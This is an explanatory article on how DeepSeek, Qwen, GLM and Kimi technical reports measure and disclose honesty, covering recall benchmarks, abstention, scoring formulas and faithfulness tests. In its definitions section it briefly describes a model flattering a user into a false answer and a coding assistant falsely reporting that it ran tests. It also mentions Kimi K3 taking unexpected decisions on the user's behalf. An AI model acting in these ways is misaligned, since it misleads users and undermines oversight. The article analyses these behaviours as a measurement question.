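# Honesty in the technical reports of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi

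## The documents, and what honesty means in them

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their model families are called DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, respectively. All four companies became known for publishing their models' parameters, or "open weights", which anyone may download and run. With most models they also publish a paper or a shorter document on how they built the model and how well it performs. These documents are the main public record of what the companies do about honesty, meaning whether a model's answers are true, whether it admits ignorance, and whether it flatters or misleads the user.

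### The four developers and their current models

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its V4 generation on April 24, 2026. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro and 284 billion for V4-Flash. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, and began to phase out V4-Pro because the new model beat it. DeepSeek's list of releases, updated to November 13, contains no V4.1-Pro. It includes an October 17 revision of V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek described as minor, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. V4.1-Flash is therefore the flagship for now, even though its name marks it as the small model of its family, and UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* described it as carrying large-scale user traffic.

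Alibaba has released two flagship models in the second half of 2026. Qwen3.8-Max came out on August 3 with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Qwen4-Max followed on November 16. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, it is the same size, but Alibaba is keeping its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba has promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

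Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes it as an update for coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. GLM-5.4 arrived on November 23 for subscribers to the company's coding plan, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* pointed out that GLM-5.4 launched without benchmark results or weights. Z.ai says it will publish the weights once it has finished hardening the model against misuse, but it has set no date.

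Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24. Moonshot promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4, according to ITHome's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布*.

Three of the four newest flagships therefore came out without weights, and only Moonshot set a date for publishing them. Without weights, it is harder to check what the developers write. An outsider who has them can repeat a test on exactly the model that the developer tested, while one who pays for access can only test whatever the company is serving that week. According to DeepSeek's own notice, it has answered requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash since September 14, so a tester who asked its service for V4-Pro in October measured a different model.

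### Reports, cards and posts

A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model scores. Its likely readers are other engineers, who want to know what is worth copying. The abstract of *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) starts with the model's size, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) and the 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. It then turns to reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) opens with "agentic" ability, which means breaking a problem into steps and carrying them out with tools. According to Hugging Face's summary, DeepSeek's V4 report covers a more efficient way of handling long texts, the computing platform on which the model ran practice tasks, and a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers, of whom 52% considered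 V4-Pro ready to replace their main coding model. A survey like that measures whether engineers like working with the model rather than whether it tells them the truth.

A model card is much shorter. It is often the front page of the repository where people download the weights, and it is meant for someone about to run the model. The card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has an introduction, a list of features, the benchmark scores and the settings behind them. These settings can differ between documents on the same model. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the card gives a top-p of 0.95, while Moonshot's launch post gives 1.0 for every result (a lower top-p excludes more of the unlikely next words). The difference probably has little effect, but anyone who wants to reproduce the score has to choose between the two values.

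Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is a launch post, written for customers and the press. Its results table has 35 rows on coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none measures hallucination, calibration or sycophancy. One vision test is labelled "ForceAnswer", which suggests that the model may not decline to answer. The post ends with a frank list of limitations, including a warning that K3 may take unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, but nothing in the list concerns false statements. Yet the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3 had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Moonshot deferred further detail on training and evaluation to its technical report, so the missing measurements may still appear there.

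Anthropic and OpenAI use another form, the system card, which describes a model's safety testing and behaviour. Its readers are safety researchers, officials and cautious business customers who have to judge whether a model is fit to deploy. Safety testers look for deception, among other things, so a system card naturally covers honesty. A paper on optimizers and attention has less room for the subject because it also has to cover the engineering, and a fair comparison between the Chinese and American documents has to allow for that.

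The table lists the main documents in date order. Several are older than the current flagship models: DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, and Zhipu's papers on GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. They belong in the list because a full paper describes training in far more detail than a launch post. The newest entry, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, is a launch post.

| Date | Developer | Model | Form of document |
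|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Technical report |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Technical report |
| May 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Technical report |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Technical report |
| August 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | Technical report |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | Technical report |
| February 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Technical report |
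| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | Technical report |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Launch post |
| 2026, after the launch | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Model card and technical report |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1 | Technical report |
| October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Launch post |

### Five properties under one word

"Honesty" can refer to at least five properties of a model: factual accuracy, faithfulness to a source, calibration (with the willingness to abstain), absence of sycophancy, and absence of deception. A model can have some of these without the others.

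Take the common belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It is not. But the error appears in a great deal of writing, and a model that learned from that writing may repeat it, and go on repeating it however anyone phrases the question. Its answer is inaccurate, because it disagrees with the world. It is not deceptive. Deception means asserting what the model's other behaviour shows it does not believe, or misreporting what it did, and this model's behaviour is all of a piece. It is sincerely wrong. (One need not settle whether a language model has beliefs in the full human sense to use this definition, since the test is whether its outputs agree with one another.)

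An answer is faithful if it contains only what the supplied text supports. If the model is asked to summarize a tourist leaflet that contains the error, a summary that repeats the error is therefore faithful, while one that corrects it without comment is more accurate but unfaithful. Developers and testers use the word "hallucination" both for false statements about the world and for invented additions to a source, so a low hallucination figure means little unless the reader knows which the test counted.

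A model is well calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right, which can only be measured over many answers. If the model states 90% confidence in its false claim about the Wall, that one error doesn't show that it is badly calibrated. It is badly calibrated if only 60% of all the answers it gives at 90% confidence are true. A model that can tell what it knows from what it is guessing can use the same skill to abstain, which means declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know.

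Suppose instead that the model answers correctly when the question is neutral, but agrees with the user once she adds that she is a geography teacher and has always taught her pupils that the Wall is visible. This is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A single wrong answer cannot show it, so a tester asks the question with and without the user's opinion and compares the answers.

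One example of deception is a model that writes the correct fact in its reasoning and then asserts the opposite in its answer. A more everyday example is a coding assistant that reports running the tests when the log contains no such run. The geography teacher's model may also be deceptive if its reasoning shows that it had the right answer when it gave way, so the categories overlap.

### Measures built from three outcomes

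Most tests of factual recall count each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. Let *c*, *w* and *a* be the shares of questions with each outcome, so that *c* + *w* + *a* = 1. The table compares two invented models on four measures based on these shares, to show how much the ranking can depend on the measure.

| Measure | Formula | Model A (*c* = 0.50, *w* = 0.40, *a* = 0.10) | Model B (*c* = 0.40, *w* = 0.15, *a* = 0.45) |
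|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy when attempting | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 56% | 73% |
| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 80% | 25% |
| Net score | *c* − *w* | 10 points | 25 points |

Model A has the higher accuracy but does worse on every other measure. A developer that reports only accuracy will present A as the better model, and readers won't be able to tell from that figure that A usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

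The measures also reward different behaviour. Suppose a model is unsure of an answer and its guess would be right with probability *p*. Under plain accuracy, a guess earns *p* on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Under the net score, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A developer that trains and selects models by accuracy therefore rewards guessing.

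The hallucination rate can also mislead, because its denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all its other answers are wrong, while a model that abstains on everything has a rate of zero and is useless. The rate can also rise while wrong answers become rarer. If a model moves from *c* = 0.30, *w* = 0.42, *a* = 0.28 to Model A's figures, its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 80%, although its wrong answers fall from 42% of questions to 40%. Readers therefore need the accuracy figure as well to interpret a reported rise in the rate, like the one for K3.

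According to ITHome, Moonshot reported that 8.3% of K3.1 Pro's individual factual statements were wrong on an internal test of deliberately difficult cases, compared with 23.4% for K3. If errors were independent of one another, an answer with ten statements would have about a 58% chance of containing at least one error at the 8.3% rate.

### Measured results, methods and bare claims

When developers write about honesty, they may report a measured result, describe a method or make a claim without evidence, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

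A bare claim comes with no evidence for the reader to check. For example, Z.ai said at launch that GLM-5.4 performs like models with two to three trillion parameters, but Xataka noted that the company had not presented benchmarks. Bare claims can still be informative, and an admission against the developer's own interest is usually more credible than a boast. Z.ai also conceded that GLM-5.4 tends to get tangled in overlong reasoning. This was consistent with an early independent test in which the model took 431 minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon took 109.

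A description of method explains what the developer did, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves. Moonshot AI attributed K3's habit of deciding things for the user to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. This explanation is useful and plausible, but the launch post gives no figure for how often K3 oversteps. Similarly, when a developer writes that it rewarded a model for admitting ignorance, this shows that it worked on the problem. Only a comparison of the model before and after, or with and without the reward, would show that the work succeeded.

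A measured result, which comes with a number and a test, is the strongest of these disclosures, but its strength depends on whether others can run the test. If the questions are public and the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the measurement. Moonshot's figures for wrong statements come from an internal test that outsiders cannot rerun. The drop from K3 to K3.1 Pro is informative if Moonshot gave both models the same questions in the same way. The 8.3% by itself cannot be compared with another company's hallucination rate, and Moonshot cautioned that it does not represent everyday use either.

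## Scores for recalling facts

Factual accuracy is the easiest of the five properties to measure. A tester asks the model short questions with known answers, with web search off, and counts how many it gets right. OpenAI's SimpleQA set the pattern in late 2024, and Chinese SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric follow it. DeepSeek's V4 report gives scores on the last three. These scores are good evidence of how well a model recalls facts, but much weaker evidence of whether it admits when it can't.

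### How the tests work

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI assembled SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A paid annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. Each question had to have one answer that would never change, so an annotator could ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not just where they met.

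The annotators also looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. One question asks which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Because the test is deliberately hard, a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong. The answer key also contains some errors. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated the test's error rate at about 3%.

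A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, given the question and the reference answer. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A wrong name counts as incorrect even if the answer expresses doubt. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with the grader on two. The shares of answers given each grade are *c*, *w* and *a* from the previous section. Anyone who runs SimpleQA in the standard way therefore learns how often the model was right and how often it declined to answer, and can publish the second figure by adding one column to a table.

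Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempting, which is 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*w* + *a*) in the notation used earlier. By this formula, a guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from guessing even when it has only a 25% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score rewards guessing, but they put the threshold higher, at 50%. They suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. A penalty of one point gives the net score, while a penalty of nine gives a positive total only if the model is right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts.

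The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's first results, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0. But GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and Claude 36.1%, so Claude had the higher net score, at −7.2 compared with −22.6 for GPT-4o.

SimpleQA had flaws of its own. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found, for example, that it had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. To produce *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version, they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked answers on which sources conflicted. They also dropped 809 questions because the publishers of the supporting pages restrict how AI companies may use those pages. Where they could choose which questions to keep, they favoured ones that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all got wrong.

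The Google team changed the grader too. For many numerical questions it now accepts a range, so an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers passes when the reference figure is 8,282. If a response lists several candidates without settling on one, the new grader marks it as not attempted, whereas OpenAI's instructions treated it as incorrect. Average scores barely changed between the two versions, but the shares of wrong and declined answers may not be comparable.

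*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes from Taobao and Tmall Group, the online shopping business of Alibaba, one of the four companies. The researchers had a language model write 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia and similar texts, removed those that four strong models all answered correctly, and put the rest through automatic checks and then human annotators. About 3,000 remained. They give the year the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne as an example of an unsuitable question, because it has two answers, 1435 and 1457. The benchmark uses the same three grades as SimpleQA.

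FACTS Parametric starts from what people actually ask. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the team collected questions in which many users had shown interest and kept the ones that models found difficult. Wikipedia has to support every answer. This is a useful rule, since a model has very likely seen Wikipedia in training, and a wrong answer then points to poor recall rather than to a fact that the model never met. (FACTS Grounding, from the same family, supplies the model with a document and tests faithfulness to it.)

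### DeepSeek's figures for V4

The main comparison in the V4 report is between V4-Pro at its maximum reasoning effort, called "V4-Pro-Max", and five other models. Each score is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Model and reasoning setting | SimpleQA Verified | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (max) | 57.9 | 84.4 |
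| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 45.3 | 76.8 |
| GLM-5.1 (thinking) | 38.1 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (thinking) | 36.9 | 75.9 |

On SimpleQA Verified, V4-Pro-Max scores about 20 points higher than the other two open models and about 18 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction. The 20-point and 18-point gaps are large enough to take seriously, but the differences between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, are too small to show which model recalls more facts. On the Chinese questions, all the models' scores are closer together, and V4-Pro-Max comes within 1.5 points of Gemini.

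DeepSeek probably measured the Kimi and GLM scores itself rather than taking them from the developers. It left some entries blank for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, explaining that their services were too busy to respond to its queries. The comparison includes no Qwen model.

DeepSeek also reports how the scores change with reasoning effort, and it tested the "base" models, which have learned from the training text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The next table compares the SimpleQA Verified scores.

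| Model | Base model | No thinking | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 30.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| V4-Pro | 55.2 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

V4-Pro gains almost 13 points between no thinking and maximum effort, nearly all of it in the last step up to maximum effort. On Chinese SimpleQA it rises from 75.8 to 84.4. A model without web access cannot learn new facts by thinking, but thinking may help it reach a fact that it has stored but cannot produce at once, for example by recalling related events or checking one candidate against another. Longer reasoning may also make the model more willing to guess, which would raise accuracy because some guesses would be right, but would also raise the number of wrong answers. The V4 report notes the improvement but doesn't choose between these explanations.

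The first two columns are also puzzling, because both models score lower as assistants without thinking than as base models, V4-Pro by 10 points and V4-Flash by 7. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek showed the base models 25 examples first and counted only answers that matched the reference exactly. But exact matching is strict, so generous marking is less likely to explain the base models' lead. In 2024, He and colleagues similarly found that training a model to be a good assistant usually lowered its factual scores, which they called an "alignment tax".

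The assistant may have scored ten points lower because it lost some of its knowledge. Or it may have learned to say "I don't know" where the base model simply produced a name, in which case the lower score would partly reflect a gain in honesty. The share of declined answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but DeepSeek's tables contain only the share of correct answers.

Model size explains much of the remaining difference in scores. DeepSeek says V4-Pro does better than V4-Flash on knowledge tests because it is larger and can retain more facts. V4-Pro's base model scores 62.6 on FACTS Parametric, compared with 33.9 for V4-Flash and 27.1 for the older V3.2. On TriviaQA, an older and easier quiz, all three are within three points of each other. A developer can therefore raise its recall score substantially by building a bigger model, without making that model more likely to answer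 "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

Recall also matters less when a model can look things up. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answered nearly every question correctly on SimpleQA Verified. When He and colleagues gave models retrieved web pages, the gap between GPT-4o and a small Qwen model shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3. DeepSeek describes answering with search as a core function of its chatbot, but its recall scores mostly describe how the model performs without search.

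### How the missing column can change the order

On SimpleQA Verified, V4-Pro-Max is 11.7 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's table omits how often each model declined to answer, so it doesn't show whether V4-Pro-Max also has the better net score. The abstention rates in the following table are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical behaviour | Net score of V4-Pro-Max | Net score of Opus 4.6 |
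|---|---|---|
| Neither model ever abstains | 15.8 | −7.6 |
| Only Opus 4.6 abstains, on half of what it missed | 15.8 | 19.3 |
| Both abstain on half of what they missed | 36.9 | 19.3 |

In the middle row, V4-Pro-Max never abstains, so it gets the other 42.1% of questions wrong and scores 57.9 − 42.1 = 15.8. Opus 4.6 declines half of the 53.8% it didn't answer correctly and gets the other half wrong, so it scores 46.2 − 26.9 = 19.3. This puts Opus 4.6 ahead, although V4-Pro-Max leads on the accuracy figures DeepSeek printed. If V4-Pro-Max never abstains, Opus 4.6 ties with it by declining about 43% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

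Accuracy does limit the net score. The score is highest, at *c*, when a model declines every question it would have got wrong, and lowest, at 2*c* − 1, when it never declines. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score at least 51.2 even if it never declined. Of the other models in the table, only V4-Pro-Max could beat that, and it would have to decline at least 84% of the questions it missed. Gemini would therefore probably stay in first place, but the order of the other models is much less certain.

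Earlier models from the same companies did differ this much. Haas and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1, in its May 2025 version, and Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA Verified and published the share of questions that each attempted. R1 attempted 96.4% and got 32.7% of all questions right. Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 19.2% right. R1 leads on accuracy and on F-score, 33.3 to 28.3. But R1 was wrong on 63.7% of the questions and Opus 4 on 16.3%, so the measured results reverse the ranking on net score, with Opus 4 at 2.9 and R1 at −31.0.

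The figures for these older models show that the hypothetical rates above are plausible. They aren't a reliable guide to how often V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 abstain, because developers can change how readily a model abstains from one release to the next.

He et al. (2024) published all three outcomes for models from each of the four Chinese developers. The table also includes results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the same experiment. The net scores can be calculated from the other columns.

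| Model, on Chinese SimpleQA | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 1.4 | 39.3 | 20.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 58.7 | 7.4 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 54.1 | 11.3 | 34.6 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 54.1 | 5.9 | 40.0 | 14.1 |
| moonshot-v1-8k (Moonshot) | 48.7 | 5.4 | 45.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 19.8 |

Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V2.5 have the same accuracy, but DeepSeek-V2.5 gave 40 wrong answers per hundred questions and Qwen-Max gave fewer than 35. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least accurate of the six models but had the fewest wrong answers. It declined to answer about half of the questions it didn't get right, the same rate as in the hypothetical case for Opus 4.6.

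The four Chinese models differed from one another, but each declined to answer far less often than Claude did. All four beat GPT-4o on questions about Chinese culture, with F-scores between 47.8 and 56.5 compared with 39.4. This advantage in knowledge matters for users in China, but it has no bearing on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

DeepSeek used the same test for V4 but reported only the equivalent of the first column. I would not infer much about the motive from this, since a table with more than twenty benchmarks and six models has little room for a breakdown of each. Still, the method for counting declined answers already existed in Chinese, and a group within Alibaba had shown how to report the result. V4-Pro's weights are open, so outsiders could measure the missing figures themselves.

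### Forced answers in the Kimi K3 results

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 has no SimpleQA score. Its closest result to a recall test is "WorldVQA ForceAnswer", which concerns pictures. *WorldVQA* (2026) describes the underlying test, which has 3,500 questions about recognizing what an image shows. The paper criticizes earlier tests for mixing recognition with other knowledge. If a model is shown a company's logo and can't give the year the company was founded, it may have failed to recognize the logo, or it may have recognized the logo but not known the year. WorldVQA is meant to isolate failures of recognition.

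Moonshot AI created this test itself. The public ranking in its *Measuring Atomic World Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models* has one column for accuracy and another for an F-score. If this is the F-score that SimpleQA uses, the two columns can differ only when a model declines some questions, so the ordinary version of the test presumably lets models decline.

For K3, Moonshot AI reported the forced version instead. K3 scored 51.0, behind Claude Fable 5 at 56.7 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.8, Claude Opus 4.8 at 39.1 and GPT-5.5 at 38.5. Moonshot says in the footnotes that it averaged the scores over three runs, but not how it forced an answer. It most likely instructed the models to give a best guess every time, though it could also have counted every refusal as wrong. Under either method, every question is scored as right or wrong, so all the other measures can be calculated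 from accuracy. K3's net score would be 51 − 49, or 2 points.

When models may decline to answer, their accuracy depends on both what they know and how cautious they are. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, but it was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, and it probably knew or partly knew some of the answers it withheld. Telling models to guess brings such knowledge into the score, so it can be a fairer way to measure how much they have learned to recognize, provided that they all follow the instruction.

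Because the test forces an answer, the result doesn't measure restraint. Suppose two models recognize the same 51% of the pictures. When free to decline, one admits that it cannot identify the rest, while the other confidently names the wrong bird or temple. A forced test gives both models 51 if all their guesses are wrong. Moonshot knew that this difference matters, because Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* had reported that every model tested was overconfident about its answers. Someone who shows K3 a photograph can normally accept "I don't recognize this" as a reply, but the published score doesn't show how often K3 would give it.

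## Faithfulness to a supplied text

A model summarizing a contract doesn't have to recall any facts, because the contract is in its prompt, but it can still add a clause that the contract doesn't contain. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), an open comparison of language models, therefore tests faithfulness separately from factual accuracy.

Greater size and web search make up for poor recall, but neither stops a model from adding unsupported details to a text it has been given, and a model that knows more has more to add. *Kimi K2* compares two models and reports that the one with better recall was less faithful to its sources. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 answered 27.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answered 13.2%. But 11.1% of DeepSeek-V3's summaries failed a check against their sources, compared with 5.5% of Qwen3's.

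### How a judge model checks an answer

Because a document has many good summaries, testers use a second model as a judge instead of the answer key used in a recall test. Suppose a news item reads: "The city closed the Elm Street bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks. Repairs will take six weeks." A model summarizes it in four sentences, and the judge compares each sentence with the item.

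| Sentence in the summary | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cracks forced the city to close the bridge on Monday. | The item supports it |
| Repairs will take six weeks. | The item supports it |
| The bridge dates from 1931. | Nothing in the item supports it |
| Drivers may want to plan another route. | Advice, with no factual claim to check |

The third sentence is unfaithful to the supplied text even if the bridge does date from 1931. Moonshot trained a judge to find such sentences and used its judgments as a reward in K2's training.

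One of the summary's three factual sentences is unsupported. That is an error rate of 33% if the test counts sentences, but one failure out of one if it counts whole summaries. The tests below count whole answers, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. In this section, "hallucination rate" means the share of answers that contain something the source doesn't support.

Judges also make mistakes. Let *h* be the true share of summaries that contain unsupported material. If the judge catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, the measured rate is *hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*. With *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, two models with true rates of 2% and 6% would have measured rates of 6.1% and 8.3%. The second model's true rate is three times the first's, but its measured rate is only about a third higher. These values of *s* and *f* may be optimistic for difficult summaries,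 on which automatic detectors have done only somewhat better than chance against human labels.

### Kimi K2's three scores

Moonshot tested K2 on three benchmarks of this type. In FACTS Grounding, three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge whether the answer keeps to the supplied document. HHEM, a small model from the document-search company Vectara, compares a summary with its source. FaithJudge, also from Vectara, covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

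Higher is better in all three columns. Vectara normally publishes hallucination rates, but Moonshot subtracted them from 100 to match the rest of its table. K2's 98.9 on HHEM therefore corresponds to a hallucination rate of 1.1%, and its 92.6 on FaithJudge to 7.4%.

| Model, without thinking | FACTS Grounding | HHEM | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 97.8 | 93.2 |
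| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.6 | 94.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.5 | 94.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 68.3 | 88.9 | 83.4 |

K2 comes first on two of the three tests and a close second on the other, well ahead of the other two open models. Moonshot modelled its training judge on FACTS Grounding, so K2 was in effect trained for that test. But K2 also did well on HHEM and FaithJudge, which use different judges, and this suggests that the training did more than raise its score with one judge.

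The order of the other models depends on the test. Qwen3 beats DeepSeek-V3 by 5.6 points on HHEM, loses to it by 7.7 on FaithJudge and ties with it on FACTS Grounding. A developer that ran only one test could truthfully report either model as more faithful, depending on which test it chose.

Vectara's own ranking of August 2025, in a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, gives the same 1.1% for K2. It also lists each model's "answer rate", the share of documents the model summarized, which Moonshot's table doesn't include. K2's answer rate was 89.5%, while the five models above it had at least 99.7%. If the 1.1% applies only to the summaries K2 wrote, K2 summarized about 89% of the documents faithfully, compared with about 99% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The missing summaries don't count against K2's honesty, since they make no false claims, but if K2 skipped the harder documents, the 1.1% makes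 it look more reliable than it was.

Moonshot listed these three tests under "factuality" and SimpleQA under general ability, so K2's factuality scores measure how well it keeps to a supplied document. The results table in the Kimi K3 launch post, a year later, includes none of the three.

Moonshot also needed faithfulness when preparing K2's training data, because it had a model rewrite reference texts in varied styles so that the same facts appeared in many wordings. In an experiment on an early version of K2, training once on each of ten rewrites gave 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the original text. An unfaithful rewrite would teach the model a false fact, which it might later repeat when no document is supplied. Moonshot therefore compared each rewritten passage with its source, but it did not report how many failed.

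### DeepSeek's claim for R1-0528

DeepSeek's best-known result on faithfulness came from an outside company, Vectara. Early in 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared the new reasoning model with the model DeepSeek had built it from. R1's hallucination rate was 14.3%, nearly four times V3's, according to CryptoNewz's *DeepSeek-R1 Hallucinates 4x More Than V3*. Vectara's analysts found that R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding details that were missing from the source but sometimes true, like the date of the bridge in the example above. The 14.3% rate is for the first version of R1, which DeepSeek has since replaced several times.

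DeepSeek released the first replacement, R1-0528, in May 2025. Its English release note listed "Reduced hallucinations" among four improvements but gave no figure (DeepSeek, 2025). Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, reported that DeepSeek put the reduction at about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarizing.

The comparison is presumably with the January version of R1, but a relative cut means little without the starting rate. If that rate was 14.3%, R1-0528 would still have added unsupported material to 7–8% of its summaries. If DeepSeek used an easier test set on which R1 failed 4% of the time, the new rate would be about 2%. The release note doesn't name a test set, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

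DeepSeek gave more detail about mathematics. For the AIME 2025 competition problems, its model card gives the old score (70%), the new one (87.5%) and the average length of the reasoning before and after. The same passage mentions only "a reduced hallucination rate", without figures, which is weak evidence of a reduction. The reduction may well be real, since Vectara had publicized the problem four months earlier and DeepSeek had reason to work on it.

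### Independent results for the four developers

Vectara has since replaced its test with a larger and harder one, because the leading models had similar scores near the top. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to the software firm DEV.co. Vectara keeps the articles private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. It also uses a newer judge, HHEM-2.3, which may score differently from the public version that Moonshot used.

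The table shows hallucination rates from May 2026, as the coding-tool vendor CodingFleet reproduced them. Lower is better here.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

The rise from K2's 1.1% to K2.6's 10.8% does not mean Kimi became ten times less faithful, because both the articles and the judge changed. Within the table, chance alone can move a rate near 10% by about 0.7 points in either direction. GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 are therefore practically tied, while V4 Pro's lead over them is probably real. The Qwen entry is a small, fast model rather than Alibaba's flagship. CodingFleet listed its score under Qwen 3.6 Flash and explained the substitution in a footnote.

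The Chinese models are no worse than the American ones on this test. Size doesn't seem to help. Among the three Claude models, the smallest has the lowest failure rate and the largest has the highest, whereas bigger models usually do better on recall tests. The difference may be due to overhelping, since a model that knows more can add more true details that aren't in the supplied text, and the test counts those as failures. All these models are older than their makers' current flagships, so the table doesn't show how faithful V4.1-Flash, Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro is.

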